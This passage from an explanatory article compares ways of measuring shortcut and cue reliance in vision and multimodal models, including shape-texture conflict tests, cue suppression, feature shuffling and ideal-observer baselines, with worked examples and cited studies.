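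One of the cues is also often hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in conflict images, they named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement among raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard to recognise.

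In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and name the texture, but people still tended to name the shape. Hermann and colleagues calculated from the same data that these people named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, when guessing would give 6.25%. People can't show a preference for a texture they don't recognise, so some of the 95.9% human shape bias may come from a failure to recognise the textures.

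### What the ratio hides

The shape-bias formula discards every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images, the texture in 2%, and neither in the other 90%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20%.

Shape bias can therefore rise because a model has become worse at recognizing texture. In one experiment by Hermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 learned its features by predicting how far an image had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary network. Yet it gave the shape answer about as often (14.2% against 13.5%) and the texture answer much less often (29.8% against 48.2%).

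*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures shape recognition on its own. Each item is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it gets both right, and local texture cannot help because the patches are the same. Across 86 models, the score correlated with shape bias at 0.64. Three kinds of training that raise shape bias, including training on repainted photographs, raised the anagram score little or not at all. They may therefore have mostly changed the models' use of texture.

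### How the label set changes the answers

ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, but the conflict test counts only those that belong to its 16 categories. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image. If rabbit isn't one of the 16 categories, the test records "cat", and the network gets credit for recognising a cat.

With the full label set, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in an average of 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted set, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. The restriction's effect on the shape-bias ratio depends on the model. For a standard ResNet-50, the ratio rises slightly, from just under 0.20 to 0.22. For a ResNet-50 trained to withstand strong adversarial perturbations (pixel changes chosen to cause errors), it falls from 0.90 to 0.74. The restriction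 makes the models' task more comparable to that of the people in the original experiment, who also had only 16 answers to choose from.

### A replacement benchmark

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and honeycomb. They make shape images by isolating the object, blurring its surface and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. They make texture images by cutting patches from inside the object and rearranging them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. The CNNs, choosing among all labels, averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

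The score uses the rank of the correct label in the model's full list of predictions:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank for image $i$. If the correct label ranks first, second and hundredth on three images, the sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 \approx 0.50$, whereas accuracy is 0.33. Kim and colleagues calculate one sensitivity for shape and one for texture, and report each as a share of the two combined. For a standard ResNet-50, texture's share is about 0.5, compared with 0.77 in the older test.

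Some comparisons between models change completely:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias in the conflict test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Blended and partly masked images | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Strong adversarial perturbations | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The older test indicates that adversarial training makes a network rely much more on shape, but the new one shows that the network gets worse at recognising both cues, especially shape. Doshi and colleagues provide independent support for the new result. They found that adversarial training was one of the methods that raised shape bias without improving the anagram score.

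The older conflict test had also produced contradictory findings about accuracy. Texture-biased networks were more accurate on ImageNet when networks shared an architecture but differed in training, while shape-biased networks were more accurate when they shared training but differed in architecture. On the new benchmark, a higher shape share was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons. The tests also gave different results when Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers at progressively lower precision, down to 2 bits. As accuracy fell, the conflict test showed a growing shape bias, whereas the new benchmark showed sensitivity to both shape and texture falling.

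The new benchmark has weaknesses too. It shows the cues separately and never in conflict, so it measures how well a model can use each cue alone. It also compares shape and texture on different classes. A model's scores for hourglass outlines and strawberry patches depend on how hard those classes are, which makes the even split between shape and texture somewhat arbitrary.

Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark by checking whether four kinds of training that should encourage the use of shape raised shape's share. All four did, but with less distinctive classes, none of the effects was statistically significant. The separate sensitivities are therefore more informative than their ratio.

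### Why one level of conflict is not enough

Even with perfectly clean cues, which cue a model follows can depend on how strong each one is. For example, the artificial model B from the first section answers with the sign of $0.3s + 0.7p$, where $s$ is the intended signal and $p$ the proxy. Suppose the intended signal points to $+1$ and the proxy has a fixed value of $-0.84$. B's score is then $0.3s - 0.588$, which is zero at $s = 1.96$. B follows the proxy when $s$ is below 1.96 and the intended signal when $s$ is above it.

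A researcher who tested B only at $s = 1.28$, the average strength in the original data, would see it follow the proxy every time. Other models would give the same result:

| Weight on proxy | Cue followed at $s = 1.28$ | Value of $s$ at which the answer switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Intended signal | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | Intended signal | 1.26 |
| 0.7 (model B) | Proxy | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | Proxy | 7.56 |

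The single test puts the models with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 at opposite extremes and cannot tell 0.7 from 0.9. The switch point is different for each, and it gives the weights directly. At that point the two cues cancel, so $w_s s^* = w_p |p|$ and

$$\frac{w_p}{w_s} = \frac{s^*}{|p|} = \frac{1.96}{0.84} = \frac{7}{3},$$

which means weights of 0.7 and 0.3 if they sum to one. This is the point of subjective equality from the height experiment, with a model in place of the observer.

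The cues in real test images vary in strength, so the results fall between 0% and 100%. If both cues vary around their averages as in the first section, B follows the intended signal in 39% of conflicts. Doubling the average strength of the intended signal raises this to 59% without any change to the model. In this artificial case, a researcher could calculate the weights from either percentage because the strengths are known, but nobody knows how strong an elephant's skin is as a cue compared with a cat's outline. A shape bias of 22% therefore shows that the model usually follows texture over shape at the cue strengths in those images, but it does not give the weight of either cue.

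As in the height experiment, using several sizes of conflict cancels out a constant bias. If B's score included an extra 0.1 in favour of $+1$, its switch point would be 1.63 with the proxy at $-0.84$ and 0.65 with the proxy at $-0.42$. The switch point would therefore move by 0.98 when the proxy changed by 0.42, and the ratio is again 7/3. If further sweeps gave different slopes, no single pair of weights would describe the model.

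### Conflicts of varying strength in real models

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, varied the strength of texture in the original conflict images by fading the background to white across six levels, until only the object had texture. At each level, they checked whether a network represented an image as more similar to one with the same shape or one with the same texture. ResNet-50 favoured shape in 2% of comparisons with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white one. Every model they tested favoured shape more often as the background faded, but at different rates. This shows how much the result depends on the images, but it doesn't give a weight ratio, because background opacity and outline clarity have no common unit.

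*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, estimated the position of a mark on a ruler from an image and a sentence. Disagreements between the two were only 5% or 10% of the scale. The experiment varied how blurred the image was and whether the sentence gave an exact value or a range. All six models gave the image more weight when it was the more reliable source, though none adjusted as much as an ideal observer would.

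The average weights don't show how the models used the two cues on each trial. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of answers exactly matched the midpoint of the range in the sentence. An image weight of 0.3 often meant that the model had copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest. Ernst and Bülthoff warned that this kind of switching could look like averaging.

Which cue a model follows can also depend on the question. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on seven kinds of conflict, including a picture of one object with the name of another written across it. When asked neutrally what the image showed, Qwen3.5 models chose the pictured object from 29.4% to 96.5% of the time, depending on the model. People chose it 67.5% of the time.

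The researchers also measured "cue fairness", which is how evenly a model divides its probability between the cues. For two cues with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, rescaled to sum to one, it equals $1 - |q_1 - q_2|$. A model that favours the object by 55% to 45% scores 0.9, and one that favours it by 99% to 1% scores 0.02. The usual ratio counts each of these as one answer for the object.

Changing the prompt could reverse some preferences almost entirely. Gemma-4-12B chose the written word 6.6% of the time under the neutral prompt and 98.7% when asked about the text, so its low score under the neutral prompt was not due to an inability to read. For shape and texture, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that neutral prompts often gave results similar to prompts asking for the shape, while prompts asking for the texture changed the answers more.

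Other preferences were harder to change by prompting. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked Gemma-4-12B about the background object, that object's share of the answers rose only from 48.1% to 68.1%. Several of the cues that were hard to shift by prompting were also hard for probes to recover from the image representation that reaches the language model. A low score for such a cue may mean that the model cannot easily extract it, even when the prompt asks for it.

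## What changes if a cue is removed instead?

A conflict test sets cues that usually agree against each other and checks which one the model follows. Suppression weakens one cue, keeps the correct answer the same, and measures how much accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues had criticised the conflict images that pair one object's shape with another's texture. They used suppression to measure how much image classifiers depend on shape, texture and colour in ordinary photographs.

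### What networks lose without shape or texture

They chose 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline but leaves large parts intact, while a 6-by-6 grid breaks up the parts as well. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping most edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

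Twenty people did the same task. Each saw only one version of a photograph, for a fifth of a second, then chose from a list of category names or clicked "not clear". The results are shares of the accuracy on unaltered photographs:

| | Shape, 9 squares | Shape, 36 squares | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
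| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (trained to match images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% lost more accuracy from the 36-square shuffle than from the texture filter. The exceptions included zebra and spider's web, which have distinctive patterns. However, the ranking of shape and texture depends on how finely one cuts the photograph. With nine squares, the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly less accuracy from the shuffle than from the texture filter.

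Shuffling squares also adds false edges where the squares meet. To check how much these edges matter, the researchers copied only the grid lines from shuffled photographs onto intact ones. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with real shuffling. The lines therefore lower the score considerably, but they don't account for the whole drop.

The same tests gave different results for other kinds of image. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. The cues a network relies on evidently depend on its training data as well as its architecture.

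### Unequal damage

A fall in accuracy reflects both how much a model uses a cue and how much information the alteration destroys. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier comparison doesn't separate the two. Burgert and colleagues' checks on their own alterations suggest that the damage was unequal. By their measure, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 36-square shuffle left 18% of the shape.

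Those two percentages aren't on a common scale either. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph five pixels sideways, the shape measures fell sharply, although the object was as easy to recognise as before. They therefore proposed a Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much an alteration blurs the distinctions between categories. It works as follows:

1. Divide each image into 21 overlapping regions (the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths) and use wavelets to measure how much fine and coarse pattern each region contains in each colour channel.
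2. Using only the unaltered images, compress these measurements to at most 512 dimensions, then find the 15 or fewer dimensions that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Place the altered images in the same space, without refitting it.
4. Compare how far apart the categories lie with how widely the images scatter within each category.

If $z_i$ is the position of image $i$, $\mu_k$ the average position of the $n_k$ images in category $k$, and $\mu$ the average of all images, the separability $J$ and the index are

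$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{unaltered}}}.$$

If blurring lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, for example, the SDI is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues then selected 800 photographs in the same way as before and altered them at many strengths. They used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion, which smoothly warps the image, to suppress shape. At comparable SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This reverses the earlier result and suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

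But the researchers had also replaced both alterations, in addition to matching the damage. Before any matching, with each new alteration at a single representative setting, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The choice of alterations must therefore explain at least part of the reversal.

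Gaussian blur also softens outlines. One measure of shape compares the direction and strength of brightness changes before and after an image is altered, with 1 meaning no difference. It was 0.57 for the blur that Jiang and colleagues used and 0.86 for the earlier bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy drop that they attribute to lost texture may therefore be due to lost shape.

The index estimates category information from handcrafted wavelet features, but a network may use information that these features miss. It also measures the separability of the unaltered images in a space fitted to those same 800 images. With up to 512 dimensions and only 50 images per category, the fit may partly separate the categories by accidental differences between these photographs. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends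 on the two alterations, the models, the dataset and the chosen features. Whether CNNs depend more on shape or on texture remains unsettled, and the answer may differ between pairs of alterations.

### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

Suppression also makes it hard to compare models, because a small loss of accuracy can mean either that a model makes little use of the cue or only that it withstands almost any damage. In the same experiments, vision transformers kept on average 84% of their accuracy under both blur and distortion, while CNNs kept 68% under blur and 72% under distortion.

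Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, proposed a measure meant to account for this. For each ImageNet class, they took the five internal features of a network that best predicted the class and showed crowdworkers which parts of the images activated them. The workers judged whether each feature was part of the object (core) or of something else (spurious). The researchers then used the core features to mark the object in about 226,000 test images.

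They tested each model with random noise added to one region at a time. Let $a_C$ be its accuracy when the noise covers everything except the core region, and $a_S$ its accuracy when the noise covers the core region. A model that relies on the object should have a high $a_C$ and a low $a_S$. The relative core sensitivity (RCS) divides the gap between them by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise:

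$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

The denominator follows from the fact that accuracies lie between 0 and 1. If the average $\bar a$ is below one half, the gap is largest when $a_S = 0$ and $a_C = 2\bar a$, which makes it $2\bar a$. If the average is above one half, the gap is largest when $a_C = 1$ and $a_S = 2\bar a - 1$, which makes it $2(1-\bar a)$. Three of the models show what the division does:

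| Model | Noise around the object ($a_C$) | Noise on the object ($a_S$) | Gap | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 57.6% | 26.9 points | 0.46 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 81.4% | 12.0 points | 0.47 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 69.3% | 58.9% | 10.4 points | 0.14 |

The wide ResNet's gap is less than half the ordinary ResNet's, but the two have nearly the same RCS. This is because the wide ResNet withstands noise so well that its largest possible gap is also less than half as large (about 25 points against 58). CLIP has a similar gap to the wide ResNet but a far lower RCS. Across 42 models available in 2022, RCS averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Singla and colleagues concluded that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features.

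RCS compares regions of an image, so it can't distinguish an object's shape from its texture. The object and background also usually differ in size, so noise over the larger region alters more pixels. For some models, noise around the object didn't lower accuracy, and it raised EfficientNet-B4's from 87.2% to 91.2%.

A higher RCS is also not always better. Singla and colleagues describe a photograph of a matchstick with most of the stick outside the frame. The flame counts as spurious because it isn't part of the matchstick, but it is good evidence that one is there, and their network used it to classify the photograph correctly.

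### Setting a cue to zero or shuffling it

Information can be removed from a photograph by blurring it, rearranging its parts or covering them with noise. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 methods for explaining models differ in only three choices: how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effect. Either of the first two choices can reverse the conclusion about model B from the first section. Model B answers with the sign of $0.3s + 0.7p$, where $s$ is the intended signal and $p$ the proxy.

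If a researcher sets the proxy to zero on every input, B answers with the sign of $0.3s$, which is the sign of $s$, and remains 90% accurate. If the researcher sets the intended signal to zero instead, B answers with the sign of $p$ and its accuracy falls to 80%. B loses accuracy only when the signal is removed, so it seems to rely on the signal.

But any model with two positive weights would score the same 90% and 80% after these changes, because a positive weight doesn't alter the sign of the cue it multiplies. Each figure is the predictivity of the remaining cue. This is a simple case of the problem Jiang and colleagues raised, since removing the signal destroys more information about the label than removing the proxy.

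The researcher could instead shuffle the proxy, giving each input the proxy value of another input chosen at random. This is the basis of the measure that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call model reliance:

$$\text{model reliance} = \frac{\text{expected loss with the cue shuffled}}{\text{expected loss with the cue intact}}$$

A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

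When the researcher shuffles the proxy, half of the inputs receive a value from an input with the same label, and B is right on 90% of them. The other half receive a value from an input with the opposite label, which reverses the proxy, and B is right on 39% of them, as in the first section. B's overall accuracy is therefore about 65%. When the researcher shuffles the signal instead, B is right on 90% of one half and 61% of the other, or about 75% overall.

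| | Proxy changed | Intended signal changed |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 90% | 80% |
| Shuffled | 65% | 75% |

With the error rate as the loss, model reliance is about 3.5 for the proxy and 2.5 for the signal, so B now seems to rely more on the proxy. (The first section gave 69% for an uninformative proxy. That proxy had an average of zero for both labels, so it varied less than a shuffled one and misled B less.)

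Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects that explain the disagreement. Replacing a value can *delete* the information it carried, and it can also *spoof* the model by inserting false information. In this example, zero favours neither label, so setting a cue to zero only deletes information. Shuffling does both, and spoofing the proxy does more harm than spoofing the signal because B gives the proxy more weight.

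Zero isn't always a neutral value. A word count of zero describes an empty answer, which a reward model would probably score very differently from one of average length. Zero can also be a poor choice inside a network. Li and Janson replaced the values of components in GPT-2-small, an early language model, as it completed sentences with the right person's name. For each component, they searched for the constant value that did the least harm, and treated that harm as the best estimate of the harm from deletion alone. For the median component, that estimate was only 11% of the harm from setting the value to zero, 18% of the harm from substituting a value from another input, and 33% of the harm from using the average. Most of the harm measured by these usual methods therefore came from the inserted value (spoofing) rather than from deletion.

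Li and Janson want to exclude spoofing because they are asking how well a model could do without a component. Someone who fears that a proxy will stop matching the intended signal would include spoofing, because they want to test the effect of a misleading proxy.

Li and Janson also measure how removing a cue changes the model's original answers, whereas suppression tests usually measure how it changes accuracy. This difference matters for B even when the researcher only sets cues to zero. Without the proxy, B gives the same answers as model A, so about 15% of B's answers change even though its accuracy doesn't. Without the signal, only about 11% change. By this measure, B depends more on the proxy than on the signal.

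The change in accuracy can even rank two models' reliance on the proxy in the wrong order. The rule from the first section that is right 94% of the time gives the proxy a smaller share of the weight than B does. Yet when the researcher sets the proxy to zero, that rule loses four points of accuracy and B loses none, because B overweights the proxy so much that it gains no accuracy from it.

### When shuffling produces impossible inputs

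The effect of shuffling a feature does depend on the model's weights. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that when a linear model is the least-squares fit to its data, shuffling a feature raises the squared error in proportion to the feature's variance times its squared coefficient. The title's warning concerns more flexible models. If two features are correlated, shuffling one creates combinations that were absent from the training data, such as pregnant men in medical records or, in an example from *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), retired children. The measured importance then depends on how the model extrapolates to those combinations.

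Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with simulated data in which an outcome depended on a weighted sum of features. Two features had a correlation of 0.9, and three independent features had the same true coefficients as those two. Shuffling each feature in turn made the correlated pair appear more important than the other three in random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 examples, but not in linear models. This matters for proxies because a proxy is by definition correlated with the intended signal, so shuffling it always produces unusual inputs.

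*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes restricted shuffles, which keep the new values closer to the original data to reduce extrapolation. But a shuffle that keeps the proxy plausible given the signal measures something narrower. Fisher and colleagues describe this version of model reliance as covering only the information in one feature that the others don't supply. If length and correctness nearly always go together, a reward model could depend heavily on length and still score low on this measure.

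### Winning a conflict and being needed

Model B follows the proxy in 61% of conflicts but loses no accuracy when the proxy is set to zero. Both results are correct because conflicts test which cue the model follows when the two disagree, while neutral removal tests how accurate it is with only the remaining cue.

A cue can seem more important in a conflict test than in a removal test, or less. For example, a classifier might read the caption whenever a photograph has one and otherwise look at the picture. It would follow the caption in every conflict, but removing all captions might barely reduce its accuracy. Another network might use shape only when the texture is ambiguous. It would always follow texture in conflict images with clear textures, but disrupting shape in ordinary photographs could still lower its accuracy a lot, because it would fail on every photograph with an ambiguous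 texture.

A CNN could therefore follow texture in conflict images and still lose more accuracy when shape is suppressed than when texture is. Jiang and colleagues also note that the two findings don't inherently contradict each other. Some researchers now run both tests on the same networks. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, combines the conflict images with shuffled and rotated patches.

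The most useful test depends on what might happen to the proxy once the model is in use. If the proxy may be missing, neutral removal is the relevant test, and B's accuracy stays at 90%. If the proxy may keep varying as before but lose its link to the label, shuffling is the relevant test, and B's accuracy is 65%. If someone may deliberately attach the proxy to wrong answers, the conflict test is the relevant one, and B's accuracy is 39%.

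## How much reliance on a proxy would be justified?

Model B, the artificial example from the first section, puts 70% of its weight on the proxy. Whether that is too much depends on how much weight is justified, which is more than zero because the proxy carries real information. The usual standard is an *ideal observer*, a rule that makes the statistically best use of every cue. A model's *excess reliance* is its reliance on the proxy minus the ideal observer's.

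### The ideal weights

In the example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the signal $s$ and the proxy $p$ are normal with means $1.28y$ and $0.84y$ and variance 1. An ideal observer compares how probable the observed values are under each label. For the signal, the squared terms cancel and leave

$$\log\frac{\exp\!\big(-(s-1.28)^2/2\big)}{\exp\!\big(-(s+1.28)^2/2\big)} = 2 \times 1.28\,s.$$

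The proxy contributes $2 \times 0.84\,p$ in the same way. The two cues are independent given the label, so their contributions add:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(y=+1 \mid s,p)}{\Pr(y=-1 \mid s,p)} = 2\,(1.28\,s + 0.84\,p)$$

The best answer is the sign of this sum, so the proxy should get $0.84/(1.28+0.84)$, or about 40%, of the weight. The accuracy is then $\Phi(\sqrt{1.28^2+0.84^2}) = \Phi(1.53)$, or 93.7%. Model B gives the proxy 30 percentage points too much weight, and model A, which gives it no weight, is 40 points too low. Each error lowers accuracy by 3.7 points.

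Accuracy barely changes near the optimal proxy share. Any share between 27% and 51% gives accuracy within half a point of the best possible, so a model with nearly ideal accuracy may still have weights some way from the ideal.

The 40% also depends on the two cues making independent errors. Suppose that, among inputs with the same label, the signal and the proxy have a correlation of 0.6. Each cue alone is as predictive as before, but the ideal weights are now proportional to $1.28 - 0.6 \times 0.84 = 0.78$ and $0.84 - 0.6 \times 1.28 = 0.07$. The proxy should get less than a tenth of the weight, and using it raises accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the proxy alone were right less than 78% of the time, its ideal weight would be negative. This could happen in a reward model if long answers tend to look more correct than they are. The ideal model would then subtract some points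 from long answers to correct for that impression.

### Measuring the excess

Hermann and colleagues applied this yardstick in their experiments on predictivity and availability. They drew both cues from normal distributions like those above, with the distance between the means setting each cue's predictivity. The 100 numbers that the network received were

$$x = \alpha_s u_s\, s + \alpha_p u_p\, p,$$

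where $u_s$ and $u_p$ are random directions and the amplifications $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_p$ control availability. A classifier that can choose its weights freely can undo the scaling, so the ideal weighting of $s$ and $p$ doesn't change.

After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 probes, made by combining 30 evenly spaced values of the signal with 30 of the proxy. In the training data the two cues usually agreed, but on this grid they point in opposite directions half the time. The reliance score compares how closely the answers $\hat y_i$ follow each cue across the $n$ probes:

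$$R = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(p_i)\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)\Big|\right)$$

Hermann and colleagues give the range of $R$ as $-1$ to $+1$ but don't state how they code the answers. That range is right only if a positive answer counts as 1 and a negative one as 0. For a model that uses both cues in the right direction, $R$ is then twice the difference between how often its answer matches the sign of the proxy and how often it matches the sign of the signal. Model B's answer matches the sign of the proxy on 84% of such a grid and the sign of the signal on 66%, so its $R$ is about $+0.35$.

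For any weighted sum of two cues, the score depends only on the ratio $k = w_p\mu_p / (w_s\mu_s)$, where $\mu_p$ and $\mu_s$ are the sizes of the means. On a fine grid, the score is $k-1$ when $k$ is below 1 and $1 - 1/k$ when $k$ is above 1. Model B has $k = 0.588/0.384 = 1.53$, and the ideal observer has $k = 0.84^2/1.28^2 = 0.43$. Hermann and colleagues define *shortcut bias* as the model's score minus that of the best linear classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis. No classifier of any kind does better than this linear one on such data.

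| Rule | Proxy's share of the weight | Reliance score | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| Ideal observer | 40% | −0.57 | 0 |
| Model B | 70% | +0.35 | +0.92 |
| Proxy only | 100% | +1.00 | +1.57 |

The last row shows that the bias can exceed 1, although Hermann and colleagues give its range as $-1$ to $+1$ too. The table also shows that a raw score of zero, which means equal use of both cues, is the wrong standard here, because a model with that score would already rely on the proxy too much.

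### What raises the excess

Nonlinear networks rely more on the more amplified cue, sometimes even when it is less predictive, while linear networks show little of this bias. The bias also grew with network depth when the proxy was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times more than the signal. When Hermann and colleagues made the signal harder to recover than the proxy, by passing it through extra random nonlinear layers before the network received it, the networks relied more on the proxy. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

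Hermann and colleagues explain the effect with the *neural tangent kernel*. A very wide network trained in small steps behaves like a method that predicts the label of each new input by combining the training labels according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. They asked how much the learned function changes when one cue is amplified slightly more. In a linear network, the function is equally sensitive to both cues, whatever their amplification. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), it is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $\alpha\mu$. With the means from the example, this would be the proxy once its amplification was more than $1.28/0.84$, or about 1.5, times that of the signal.

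The difference between the two cues first appears in the ninth derivative, so the theorem establishes the direction of the preference but not whether it is large enough to matter. The proof also approximates the ReLU kernel by a quadratic and assumes that inputs with the same label lie close together. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to this assumption because examples in real datasets scatter widely. In their analysis of linear networks, a feature shared by most of the training examples has more influence on the output, but only if the examples scatter. In a small two-dimensional test with a ReLU network, changing the proportions of the groups moved the class boundary when the groups were spread out but not when they were tight.

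Lim and colleagues call this influence shortcut learning even though their linear network is the best linear fit to the training data. Hermann and colleagues' measure would show almost no bias in such a network. So a model can learn a shortcut in the ordinary sense, and fail when the proxy's link to the label breaks, even if it relied on the proxy no more than its training data justified.

### What availability means outside artificial data

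Amplification is easy to set in an artificial dataset, but there is no known value for the amplification of the background in a photograph. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which adopts the same two concepts, notes that availability is much harder to define uniquely than predictivity. Its own measure works only for one kind of artificial feature, the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), and rates the parity of longer strings as less available.

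For real images, Lim and colleagues propose measuring how well a way of labelling the inputs fits the network's kernel. If $g$ lists the labels and $K$ is the table of similarities between inputs, the availability of $g$ is

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the table. It is high when the network already treats inputs with the same label as similar. In digit images with a white patch as the proxy, a larger patch had higher availability. They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and on photographs of celebrities. In both, the shortcut label had higher availability than the true one. However, Lim and colleagues had picked the shortcut labels by inspecting what the network predicted. The result shows that availability and reliance go together,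 but it is weaker evidence that one could use availability to predict reliance in advance.

A simpler measure, which needs no network, is how much of the variation between images each cue accounts for. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, calculated this for handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour matched the class 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variance and the digit class for 17%. As this would suggest, the network learned colour first, but the digit class came to dominate later in training. Adding random noise to the images prolonged the reliance on colour, and updating the network on smaller batches of examples reduced it. A measured excess therefore applies only to one stage of one training run, and could differ in another run on the same data.

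Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove a related result for two-layer networks. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as how much it varies between examples, divided by its size. Early in training, on examples where the usual correlation holds, the intended signal contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_p/R_s$ to the output, where $R_p$ and $R_s$ are the ratios for the proxy and the signal. If the proxy's ratio is a twentieth of the signal's, that contribution is at most about 0.07, with labels of $\pm 1$. The bound holds even if the signal predicts the label better than the proxy does. At this stage, the network behaves somewhat like an observer who weights cues by how little noise they have and neglects how well they predict the answer.

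### Perception or weighting

In the artificial data, a linear classifier can recover both cues equally well, so the network's preference for an amplified proxy is not justified. It is less clear how much reliance on a proxy is justified with photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the kind of bird was 99% predictive, and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on test images where the background conflicted with the bird, much more than it would for a Bayes-optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour made the networks rely more on the bird.

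The 99% describes the label attached to each bird, but a network has to identify the bird from pixels. A small bird on a busy background may be hard to identify, which makes it a noisier cue for the network than for someone who knows the label. An observer who sees the bird less clearly should rely more on the background. In the two-cue example, suppose the model reads the signal with added noise that doubles its variance to 2. The signal's ideal weight is its mean divided by its variance, so it falls from 1.28 to 0.64, while the proxy's stays at 0.84. The proxy's ideal share of the weight is then 57%, and model B's excess shrinks from 30 percentage points to 13.

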